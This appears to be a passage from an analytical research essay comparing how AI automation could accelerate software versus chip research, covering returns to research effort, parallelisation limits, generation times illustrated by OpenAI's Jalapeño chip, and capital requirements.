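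Commercial design software has similar functions. Synopsys, one of the main suppliers, sells a program called DSO.ai that searches through the many possible settings for a chip's layout. In early 2023 it announced that customers had used the program on 100 commercial designs. The count shows that chip companies trust the tool with real products, but it doesn't measure how much of the design work AI did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in October 2025 that the company's models had substantially reduced the area of components in a chip it was developing with Broadcom. He added that human designers could have found the same improvements, but that it might have taken them another month. Brockman has a stake in this claim about speed, though the claim is fairly modest.

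AI companies have also begun to attempt whole designs. Redwood Nano, from the start-up Architect Labs, runs transformer models on an AMD chip whose circuits the user can reprogram. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, reports the company's claim that an AI system wrote the circuit description, the test material, the drivers and the other low-level software in under two weeks. He calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The prototype shows that the design works as a circuit, but the design's performance as a dedicated AI chip is still a forecast, because a reprogrammable chip lets engineers skip the physical layout for a particular factory, the manufacturing and the testing of the finished product.

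Architect Labs' second project, a general-purpose processor called Frostbite, exists only in simulation. The company says that a cluster of Frostbite's processing units is on average 4.59 times as efficient as an ordinary small core, which it does not name. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that the cluster was 6.02 times as efficient on the ten test programs that the agents could use to tune the design, and 3.83 times as efficient on the 15 that they had not seen. The comparison core is a simple one of the kind that phones use for background work, and existing software doesn't run on Frostbite.

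The agents did best when a computer could quickly score their attempts, as AI does in software research. They began without a design, read research papers and tried out ideas as simple programs. Their first specification was 141 pages long, and the team deleted it after a circuit design showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible. The agents made progress after that, when groups of them proposed changes in parallel and tested each change against a fast software model of the chip.

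TechSpot also mentions that an agent from another start-up, Verkor, designed a processor in 12 hours, and that a conventional core can take a large team years. These times don't show how much AI speeds up the work, because the conventional team produces a chip that a customer can buy, while these companies have published designs of different size and quality at much earlier stages. A fair comparison would need people and AI to work on the same chip to the same standard, much as METR had its participants speed up the same program.

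### Factories and materials

AI contributes least to the manufacturing half of chip research. Process development means getting a factory to make a new generation of smaller or better transistors. It includes finding suitable materials and raising the yield, which is the share of chips that work. To learn whether a change to one of the hundreds of steps helped, an engineer often has to run silicon wafers through the factory, which may take weeks or months. AI can suggest what to change, but it can't speed up these tests.

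Chip factories use machine learning to find defects in images of wafers. Nvidia said in 2024 that TSMC was starting to use Nvidia's software, which includes some generative AI, to speed up the calculation of the patterns that machines print onto silicon. Like the computer that ran Benjamin Jones's regressions in a minute, these programs do one heavy calculation inside a process that people run, rather than taking over an engineer's job.

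So even if a design team handed nearly all its work to AI, people and machines would still do a large part of hardware research. Existing factories could make the better designs, but improvements that depend on better transistors would be limited by the pace of factory work.

### Measuring the share in both fields

None of these figures is the x in the task models. To measure x for software, a company would need a record of how its researchers divided their time before AI. If they spent 30% of their time on tasks that AI now does equally well by itself, x is about 30%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies track headcount, use of computation, and how researchers spend their time. It describes the actual extent of automation as uncertain and notes that most benchmarks cover software engineering and omit steps such as choosing research ideas.

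For hardware, the published numbers are further from x because none of them measures the share of chip engineers' work that AI does. Synopsys counts chips, Google counts blocks, and start-ups count days. Epoch's list of sixty tasks could serve as a model for chip research, but it describes the work of an AI company. Measuring AI's share of the work of process engineers at TSMC would require a different list, and probably TSMC's agreement to publish the results.

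The capital share of research spending, one of the proposed measures, would be misleading for comparing the fields. It is the fraction spent on machines and computation instead of people, and in an AI company it should rise as AI replaces staff. But chip research already spent heavily on equipment before AI could do any of it, so it could have a high capital share with very little automation. The comparison would have to separate spending on computation that runs AI workers from spending on wafer-processing machines in chip research and on computation for experiments in software research.

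## How much progress does extra research effort buy in each field?

The share of research that AI does determines how much AI adds to research effort. How much that extra effort improves chips and algorithms depends on r, the number of times the technology eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, uses an r of about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. With those values, permanently doubling effort in both fields would eventually make chips 2^5 = 32 times as good as they would otherwise have been, but algorithms only 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as good.

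The two values come from different kinds of data, and the gap between them depends a lot on whose work counts as research effort, so hardware's apparent enormous advantage is uncertain.

### Dividing growth in technology by growth in effort

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. The hardware value comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied Moore's law. They measured the technology by the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. They measured effort by the effective number of researchers, which is the total research spending of semiconductor companies and equipment makers divided by the wages of skilled workers. This number was about 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971.

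Over those 43 years, the transistor count doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled about 4.2 times, so the transistor count doubled about five times for each doubling of effort.

The paper is better known for a more pessimistic finding from the same data, that the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to maintain its old pace. Chip research did get harder, but an 18-fold increase in effort is small compared with a roughly three-million-fold increase in transistors.

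A field can also progress very quickly and still have a low r, if its research effort grew even faster. AI software is an example. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the growth of training efficiency for language models at 1.1 a year, continuously compounded, which means it triples every year. The equivalent rate for transistor counts is about 0.35. But from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew at 0.85 a year and its spending on computation at 1.3. Ho and Whitfill give computation a weight of 0.67, their estimate of its share of research spending, so total research input grew at about 1.15 a year:

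r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

AI software improved three times as fast as chips, yet its r on this measure is about a fifth as high.

### Estimates for software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers measure how much stronger each new version plays, and Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew at 55% a year and testing at 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4.

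Erdil and colleagues then fitted the whole research equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish, allowing for random variation and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when the engine adopted a neural network. This gave an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the rate of progress by the growth rate of effort is accurate when a technology improves at a steady pace, as chips did. In the fitted model of Stockfish, progress was slowing because effort was not growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Division then overestimates r, because it attributes to the growth in effort early gains that would have come without it. If effort did not grow at all, any progress would imply an infinite r.

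For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and the number of authors who had published on the subject. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and used that one rate of improvement to narrow it. In the table, the doubling times for effort in these four fields are calculated from the other figures.

| Field and period | Technology doubles in | Research effort doubles in | r by division | r by fuller method (90% range) |
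|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 2 years | 10 years | 5 | none |
| Chess engine, 2013–2024 | 1.3 years | 3 years | 2.4 | 0.83 (about 0.6 to 1.1) |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.7 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 4.2 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.5 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

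SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources. Neither usually relies on the methods behind modern AI. The figure for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, measures how much less data the algorithms need, which doesn't always mean they need less computation.

Analysts disagree about which row matters most. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts more weight on chess because chess has the best data. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, prefer computer vision because it is much closer to current AI. It's hard to prefer either outright, since the chess estimate is more reliable but less relevant. *GATE*, Epoch AI's growth model, uses a default of 1.25 for software, based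 on these results as a group.

Ho and Whitfill added language models, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate, and only their 90% range, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. For language models, r is therefore about 1.9 when effort is measured by papers, but 0.96 when it is measured by OpenAI's staff and computation. The lower figure could be too low, because division understates r when progress is speeding up. Ho and Whitfill assumed a constant pace, but they acknowledge that progress may have accelerated with models trained to reason at length before answering.

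Eth and Davidson argue that most of the published values are too low, in part because they measure only how efficiently developers train a model. Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, multiply those gains and could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that no efficiency measure captures could plausibly double it again. Their best guess for r is therefore between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

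These adjustments raise the measured progress without raising the measured effort. That's correct if the original count of researchers already included the people who made the extra improvements. A count of everyone who publishes on language models probably includes many of them. The adjustments wouldn't make sense for Stockfish, because its rating already reflects the finished program.

### How much of the gap comes from the data?

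Erdil and colleagues point out that effort can grow much faster on a narrow definition of a field than on a broad one, especially when the field is new and starts from a low base. The choice of definition affects the estimate of r far more for software than for hardware. If the hardware calculation used all research in the United States instead of research at chip companies, r would rise from 5 to just under 7, because national research effort grew 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, compared with about 6.7% in the chip industry from 1971. If the calculation for language models used the growth in American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year, r would rise from 0.96 to about 16.

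The figure of 16 is unsuitable because most programmers contribute nothing to language models. But counting only OpenAI's staff and computation is too narrow. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. Language models use them, but much of the inspiration came from work on computer vision. Including academics and neighbouring fields would probably make measured effort grow more slowly and raise r by an unknown amount.

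Eth and Davidson make one rough estimate for software using nearly the same method that Bloom and colleagues used for chips. They divide the typical improvement in many kinds of algorithms, 28% a year on problems with large amounts of data, by the 7% annual growth in programmers and graduates from 1970 to 2014. This gives an r of about 4, close to the value for chips. They advise readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate, and r can be much lower in an old field, as it is in linear programming. Still, the estimate suggests that part of the gap between 5 and 1.25 comes from comparing a mature industry with a young one.

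AI chips are themselves young products. Transistor count also differs from FLOP/$, which is what matters for effective compute. If FLOP/$ doubles every 2.5 years, as Biological Anchors assumed, the same growth in research effort gives an r of about 4. If research on AI chips is now growing 30% a year, r would be about 1, close to the estimate for OpenAI. The 30% figure is only an illustration, but the data can't rule it out because they cover general-purpose chips and end in 2014.

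Counting only labour favours hardware in the comparison. The spending in Bloom and colleagues' data includes equipment, which has a weight of 30% in hardware research in the Full Takeoff Model. If equipment stayed fixed while labour grew, r would be about 70% of 5, or 3.5. Ho and Whitfill make the same kind of correction for software. Computation has a weight of about two thirds there, so they divide r by three, which lowers their range from 1.2 to 1.9 down to about 0.4 to 0.6.

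Hardware would stay ahead even if equipment mattered as much in chip research as computation does in AI research, since a third of 5 is about 1.7. Both corrections assume that the equipment or computation doesn't grow at all, which is too pessimistic for a period when companies are buying more of both. They also assume a particular formula for how far extra labour can make up for the shortage, which is a separate dispute.

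AI companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so it's also hard to tell whether the researchers or the chips produced the better algorithms. Chan and colleagues expect this to inflate estimates of r for software, because the gains from algorithms such as the transformer depend on scale. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers try more complex ideas. If so, part of the return credited to software research is due to better hardware.

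Another problem is that the software loop depends on the cost of running AI, but most estimates for AI software measure the cost of training it. Eth and Davidson found some reassurance in image recognition, where the cost of running a system halved about every 15 months and the cost of training one about every 16. Hardware doesn't have this problem, since a chip with twice the FLOP/$ lowers both costs.

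It is also unclear whether the measured effort caused the measured progress. Erdil and colleagues tested this on Bloom and colleagues' data for US productivity and could not reject the possibility that research effort had no effect. They say a similar criticism applies to the other fields Bloom and colleagues studied, including Moore's law, and they cite earlier critics who found the conclusions about Moore's law especially sensitive to how effort is measured. It would be strange if chip research had no effect on chips, so I doubt the exact value of 5 more than the existence of a return. The chess data pass the same test, though researchers may also have worked harder on the engine when it looked promising.

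Past returns may not continue in either field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and balancing model size against the amount of data. The chip industry has a much longer record, with about 21 doublings at a nearly constant pace, but that record comes from decades of fitting more transistors onto each chip. Future gains may have to come from other kinds of improvement.

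Hardware research probably has the higher r, because even the least favourable corrections to the long-run data leave it above most comparable software estimates. A four-to-one ratio is much less certain. The recent growth of research on AI chips could shrink that ratio considerably, and nobody has published an estimate for those chips comparable with the ones for language models.

### The immediate effect of more researchers

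The evidence is worse for λ, the parallelisation penalty, which determines how much extra effort speeds up progress at first. In the chess data λ is 0.39, so doubling the effort initially makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues took from Ho and Whitfill's three fields average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which measures how quickly progress gets harder. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the effort would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which would imply that adding researchers makes each one more productive.

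Increasing returns to adding researchers aren't very believable. A review of earlier studies that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns. The high estimates of λ mostly reflect how little information the data contain. Erdil and colleagues' 90% range for λ in computer vision runs from 0.3 to 6. When effort and technology both grow at steady rates, a high λ with a high β fits the data about as well as a low λ with a low β, so only their ratio is clear.

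For chips, λ and β are almost impossible to estimate separately because both series grew steadily. Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ was 1, which implies a β of 0.2. If λ were 0.4, β would be 0.08 and r would still be 5. The data therefore can't show whether doubling the number of researchers would speed up chips or algorithms more in the first year.

If λ is the same in both fields, r differs only because research gets harder at different rates. *GATE* uses a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32 for software. After ten doublings of efficiency, a team of fixed size would then improve algorithms at about 11% of its original rate. With the same λ and an r of 5, a hardware team would still improve chips at about 57% of its original rate after ten doublings. Extra effort produces more progress in hardware because chips can improve much further before the same work becomes ineffective.

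### A sudden surge of AI researchers

All these estimates come from periods when research effort grew much more slowly than it might once AI does most of the work. In the research equation, adding researchers always speeds up progress, however many there already are. With a λ of 0.4, a thousand times the effort makes progress 16 times as fast, and a billion times the effort makes it about 4,000 times as fast.

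Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulator would help by letting them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology and gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as another example. The parallelisation technology available at any given time limits how much research effort a field can use.

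He thinks that in the past fields were usually short of researchers rather than ways to coordinate them, so the historical data mostly show what happens below the ceiling. If AI increases research effort faster than the ceiling rises, progress will be slower than those data suggest, even if the estimate of r is correct. Historical growth rates would still help estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find. But a forecast would also require an estimate of how quickly research can improve the tools for working in parallel, and there is almost no evidence on that.

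Eth and Davidson expect the parallelisation penalty to be smaller for AI systems than for people, since developers can copy AI systems and let them share databases. Trammell agrees that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But he objects that even a much higher ceiling is still finite, and that some steps have to happen in order however well the researchers coordinate. Agents that think alike may also duplicate each other's work.

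This argument applies to both fields, but for the same increase in effort it probably applies more strongly to hardware. Effort in chip research took about ten years to double, while OpenAI's staff doubled in about ten months. A tenfold increase within a year would be far faster than either field has experienced, but the difference would be much greater for chip research. The software data also already reflect some of the inefficiency of absorbing new researchers quickly. Chip research also depends on factory tests that more AI engineers can't speed up, although agents can test many circuit designs in parallel, as they did for Frostbite.

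Software is likely to get the larger surge in research effort, though. In the earlier example, with 75% of software research and 50% of hardware research automated, the maximum boost to effort was eight times as large in software. Software research could therefore reach its ceiling first, even if that ceiling is higher. While people still direct the work, their limited attention also helps set the ceiling. If a researcher can keep track of 20 agents, the next 20 won't add much until the agents need less supervision or somebody builds better tools for managing them.

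Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed length of time. The size at which extra agents stopped helping would indicate the ceiling on useful group size, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that ceiling rises. Researchers could run a similar experiment on circuit design, but it would be much harder for chip manufacturing because each group would need its own wafers and time on the machines.

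## How long does each loop take to complete?

The returns to research determine how much a technology eventually improves, but a feedback loop also depends on how soon it improves. A discovery speeds up later research only after it has led to better or cheaper AI and researchers have started using that AI. Ord calls the time for one full round the generation time, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease. A round of software research currently takes from hours to several months. A new chip design takes roughly two to four years, and a new way of making chips takes longer.

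### A round of software research

A team with an idea for a better training method might test it on small models, repeat the promising tests on larger ones, use the method to train a new leading model, and then give that model to its own researchers. The small tests can be quick. In METR's experiment on speeding up a fine-tuning program, participants had eight hours for all their attempts. The final training run takes much longer, about three months by Forethought's March 2025 estimate.

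For example, one round might take five months, with two weeks for the idea and the small tests, a month for the larger tests, three months for the training run, and two weeks for final checks and deployment. AI that did the idea and the small tests instantly would shorten the round by only a tenth. How long the larger tests and the training run take depends mostly on how much computing power the company has, so AI shortens them indirectly, by finding algorithms that need less of it.

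The long training run is hard to avoid because developers usually have to start pretraining from scratch to benefit from a better pretraining method. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. If a company trains its leading models one after another, it can't use a discovery made halfway through a run until the next run begins about six weeks later, so the better model arrives four and a half months after the discovery.

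The developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If algorithms become four times as efficient, the same chips can quadruple the old model's effective compute in three months, double it in six weeks, or match it in about three weeks. Shorter runs therefore produce less capable models than longer ones would. Eth and Davidson have explored what would happen if every generation trained faster than the last, though they don't suggest this could go on indefinitely. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that further research can't reduce.

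Many software improvements don't need a new pretraining run. Fine-tuning takes much less time, and a more efficient way of running a finished model helps as soon as engineers install it. Ord estimates that the quickest rounds take seconds. In these, an AI redesigns its own scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. He thinks such a loop would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Forethought expects developers to start with the quickest kinds of improvement and move to slower ones as the quick ones run out. The average round could then get longer even while AI speeds up each kind of research.

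While research is only partly automated, waiting for people also lengthens each loop. An agent that finishes an experiment at midnight may have to wait until morning for someone to choose the next one. That delay adds little to a three-month training run, but it can make up most of a round that would otherwise take an hour.

### From a chip design to working chips

The hardware loop has more stages. Engineers choose the chip's architecture (its main parts and how data moves between them), then design, check and lay out the circuits, and send the final layout to the factory (tape-out). The silicon is then fabricated, joined to memory and other parts (packaging), and installed in a data centre. A training chip completes the loop only when a new model has trained on it, while a chip for running finished models helps as soon as the company can run more AI workers on it.

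The best-documented recent example is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI (2026) reported that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes that no advanced high-performance chip of this kind has been developed faster. A chip of this class usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

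The comparison makes Jalapeño look faster than it was, because the two periods probably start at different points. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that design work began in mid-2024 and tape-out was in November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI began to hire the team. Those 16 months are still between 44% and 67% of the usual time.

It's also unclear how many of the saved months came from AI. OpenAI credits its own models, Broadcom's expertise, and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers. All About Circuits reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the extent to which the models shortened the schedule "was very surprising to us". But in 2025 he had said that people might have needed only another month to find the reductions in circuit area that the models found. Shan and colleagues report reductions of 8% and 10% in the area of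 two kinds of arithmetic unit, which improve the chip but don't show how much sooner it was ready.

The factory stages are easier to estimate. In *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture*, Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff add up the time for design, layout preparation, fabrication and packaging. Their 2023 model allows 12 weeks of fabrication for older processes and 20 weeks for the most advanced one they include, followed by about six weeks of packaging. An advanced chip therefore needs about 26 weeks after tape-out, even with no queue at the factory.

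Jalapeño fits this closely. In late August 2026, Shan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had worked with the actual silicon for only three months, so the first chips probably came back in late May, about six months after tape-out. OpenAI planned to first deploy the chip by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expected production to grow gradually during 2027, with most of that year's output coming near the end.

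| Stage of Jalapeño | Approximate time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring to tape-out | 16 months | Engineering work, which AI can shorten |
| Tape-out to first working chips | 6 months | Fabrication and packaging |
| First chips to planned deployment | 7 months | Testing, software and server assembly |
| First deployment to large-scale output | up to 12 months | Factory capacity |

The whole schedule lasts more than three years, and the celebrated nine months are less than a quarter of it. Even if AI had eliminated the first 16 months, OpenAI would still have waited about 13 months for the first deployment and two years for large numbers of chips. An established chip company can be quicker after tape-out. Nvidia's Rubin taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, and Nvidia was starting to ship Rubin systems to customers by late August 2026.

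Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, writes that design problems that used to take weeks to fix now often take days, and considers it credible that development cycles will shrink to a third of their current length. This is a personal impression. Given Jalapeño's schedule, cutting the cycle that much would require faster factory work as well as faster design.

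AI could save factory time by preventing mistakes. If engineers find a serious error in the first chips, they have to correct the design and wait about six more months. Verification that catches one such error before manufacturing could therefore save as much time as a large speed-up in the original design work. AI can also shorten the work that follows once the chips arrive. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped write the low-level programs that run language models on Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues think this is why the company got unfamiliar models working on the chip so quickly.

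Chip companies overlap their projects, so they can release new designs more often than the length of one project suggests. In August 2026, OpenAI had a second version of Jalapeño in the factory before it had deployed the first. But overlap doesn't shorten the loop, because an AI that runs on the first version can't influence a second version that has already gone to the factory. The earliest version it can help design is the third.

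### Waiting for factories and electricity

A finished design may also have to queue. Ning and colleagues calculate its wait as the number of silicon wafers ahead of it divided by the number the factory processes each month. If 200,000 wafers are waiting at a factory that handles 100,000 a month, a new order waits two months before its own 20 weeks begin. They usually set the queue to zero because factories keep this information private.

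Zero is too optimistic for AI chips in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes capacity in TSMC's N3 process family, which is used to make Jalapeño, as one of the biggest constraints on new AI computation. SemiWiki quotes TSMC as saying that customers now engage with it at least two to three years in advance. A company can design its chip during that period, and one that has already reserved capacity can switch it to a new design. But designing a chip in nine months doesn't help a newcomer much if the factory has no capacity to make it.

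Data centres add another delay. Shan and colleagues say that connections to the electricity grid repeatedly take longer than either the chips or the buildings, and that some operators install gas turbines on site to avoid the wait. AI may help to plan these projects, but transformers and turbines would still take time to arrive. Putting better chips in an existing data centre can avoid part of the delay. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to do as much work as possible per watt because electricity limited the company more than money or floor space did.

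### New manufacturing processes

Some hardware gains depend on smaller or better transistors, which need a new manufacturing process. TSMC began high-volume production with its N2 process in the fourth quarter of 2025. *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) quotes chief executive C.C. Wei as saying that N2's successor, A14, should follow in 2028. Compared with N2, A14 should use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed or run 10% to 15% faster at the same power. It should also fit nearly 20% more circuitry onto a chip of the same size.

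The gap between N2 and A14 is about two and a half years, but the research round is longer because work on A14 began several steps of development and testing before 2028. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October earnings call, gives 2027 as the start of trial production, a year before full production. AI can't speed up the factory tests, so much of that schedule would remain even with excellent AI.

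New equipment takes longer to adopt. TSMC plans to start using High-NA EUV, a newer generation of the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, in 2030. Wei said the technology would be mature by then and cheap enough for large-scale production. Part of this lag is therefore a business decision, and TSMC could adopt the machines sooner if AI companies paid enough for earlier gains. Ord gives a successor to EUV itself as an example of a feedback loop that takes decades.

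Factories also take years to build and bring into production. Wei estimates two to three years for construction and another one to two to reach full output. Ning and colleagues allow three to four years before production begins. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona factory was complete by April 2026, but in October the company was still installing equipment and planned volume production for the third quarter of 2027.

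Some projects look quicker. In the same October call, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, where it already has a large site, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. The company may have started preparing earlier, and it already knows the process. Copying an existing factory is part of chip production, but research on a new process also has to wait until some factory can use it.

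### Old chips and new chips

A better algorithm can improve a company's whole fleet of chips as soon as engineers install it, while a better chip design improves the fleet only as new chips arrive. The second version of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, for example, should do about 25% more work per watt than the first, but OpenAI had to have it manufactured to get that gain. In less than two weeks, better software more than doubled the amount of text the first version could generate per second in some settings. That software was new and probably had many easy improvements left, so this isn't a normal rate of progress.

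How long the hardware delay lasts depends on how fast the fleet is growing. Suppose the stock of chips grows k-fold each year and nobody retires any. The chips that existed a year ago now make up 1/k of the fleet, so the share less than a year old is:

share under a year old = 1 − 1/k

If k is 3, two thirds of the fleet is less than a year old. The table shows how quickly a new design would spread if every factory switched to it on the same day.

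| Annual growth of the fleet | Share after 6 months | Share after 1 year | Share after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.25 | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| k = 2 | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| k = 3 | 42% | 67% | 89% |

Forethought estimates growth from Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which as of March 2025 had been doubling about every 12 months. This gives a k of about 2, so about half the fleet would be less than a year old. If a new design doubled the computation per chip and took over all production, the average chip in the fleet would do 1.5 times as much computation after one year and 1.75 times as much after two.

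Revenue is an imperfect guide, and this figure is more than a year and a half old. It also measures dollars, while effective compute depends on FLOP, and a dollar spent more recently buys more FLOP. If FLOP/$ doubles every 2.5 years, as Biological Anchors assumed, doubling the dollars each year gives a k of about 2.6 for computation. About 62% of the fleet's computation would then come from chips less than a year old.

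Rapid growth makes the old fleet less of an obstacle to the hardware loop. At k = 3, a new design could make up half the fleet in less than eight months, compared with about three years at k = 1.25. Retiring old chips shortens this time, and owners have good reason to do so when electricity is scarce and new chips do more per watt. A developer can also use its newest chips for its largest training run before they spread through the whole fleet. But factories switch to a new design at different times, so designs spread more slowly in practice than in the table.

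### The delay in the Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model includes a delay between designing a better chip and releasing it commercially. Davidson's best guess for this delay is one year, with a low value of zero and a high value of 2.5 years. Readers can change the model's settings in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The high value is his estimate of the time needed to build a factory. The low value applies to new designs that existing production lines can print almost immediately, and the best guess averages over improvements that do and don't need new factories. The model has no separate delay for producing the chips in quantity. After release, new chips still take months or years to become a large part of the world's computation, as in the fleet calculation above.

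A new chip design on an existing process takes about a year to get from tape-out to first shipments. Rubin took about ten months, and OpenAI's plan for Jalapeño implied about 13. As Forethought says, an existing line may start printing a new design within weeks, but fabrication and packaging alone take about six months, so an estimate of zero is too low.

The high value now looks too short for improvements that need new factories. Wei's figures imply three to five years from the start of construction to full output. Davidson has also accepted that a sudden boom could lengthen the delay, because the companies that make factory equipment might have to build new factories too. So the average over both kinds of improvement should probably be above one year, unless nearly all the gains come from new designs. Davidson agrees that longer delays would make software relatively more important in the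 model.

### Why generation time limits explosive growth

Lags also affect what kind of growth is possible. With full automation and an r above 1, the usual research equation produces explosive growth, with the technology reaching infinity at a finite date. The equation treats progress as continuous, so every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. Ord instead models progress in separate rounds. Each round adds a finite amount to the technology, so it can become infinite only after infinitely many rounds.

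Infinitely many rounds can fit before a finite date only if their lengths add up to a finite total. They do in Solomonoff's toy model, where rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. If every round takes five months, or if the rounds shrink but never below one month, the total grows without limit and the technology never reaches infinity, however much each round adds.

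Generation time also has to approach zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. If the second, third and fourth rounds take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total still grows without limit. Ord proves that explosive growth in this sense requires the lengths of the rounds to have a finite sum and the technology to have no upper limit, so larger gains per round can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly.

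Ord acknowledges that few modellers expect a real technology to become infinite. They use such equations to describe a period of rapid acceleration that ends when something the equations left out becomes important. A minimum generation time could end this acceleration. If rounds start at five months and each is 10% shorter than the last, they reach about one month after some 40 months. If rounds then can't get any shorter, and each still multiplies the technology by the same factor, growth becomes a fast exponential.

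Even then, growth could be extremely fast. A technology that doubled in every one-month round would improve about 4,000-fold in a year. If the gain per round kept rising, the technology would improve faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord's result is a good reason to distrust the finite dates some models give for infinite progress, but it gives little reason to expect AI progress to be gradual.

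With today's factories, fabrication and packaging take 26 weeks, so the hardware loop could finish only about twice a year even if design, installation and training took no time. The software loop has no obvious minimum length because a developer can always choose a smaller training run, but the shortest rounds improve only small parts of the system.

A loop with a shorter generation time isn't necessarily stronger, because the gain per round also matters. A hardware round that takes 30 months and quadruples FLOP/$ has the same average doubling time, 15 months, as a software round that takes five months and makes algorithms 26% more efficient. Ord warns against substituting doubling time for generation time. Doubling times can shrink because rounds get shorter or because each round brings a larger gain, and only shorter rounds can make the level of technology reach infinity at a finite date.

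He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Outsiders can already partly work out generation times for chips from tape-out and shipping dates. AI companies announce when they release a model, but outsiders can't tell from the release date when the company's own researchers began to use it or which earlier model helped to build it.

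## What capital does each loop need, and where does each reach its limit?

Automation gives both fields more researchers, but researchers also need equipment. Software researchers need chips to test their ideas. Chip engineers need design software, test wafers, manufacturing machines and eventually a factory. If AI labour becomes plentiful and the equipment doesn't, research can go only as fast as the equipment allows. A more distant limit is that algorithms and chips can improve only so far, however much anyone spends on them.

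### What the money buys

The main capital in software research is computation. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. In its data on who uses AI chips, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computation for 2026, roughly triple the year before, although this figure includes chips that serve customers.

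Most research computation goes to experiments. Before the final training run for a finished model, a company tests ideas at various scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies are catching up with the leaders and can copy others' discoveries, but they evidently still need experiments.

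Spending on hardware is larger but harder to interpret.

| Company | What the money pays for | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Computation for research and development, 2025 | $9 billion |
| Anthropic | Training models, 2025 | $4 billion |
| Nvidia | All research and development, year to January 2026 | $18 billion |
| TSMC | Factories and equipment, 2025 | $41 billion |

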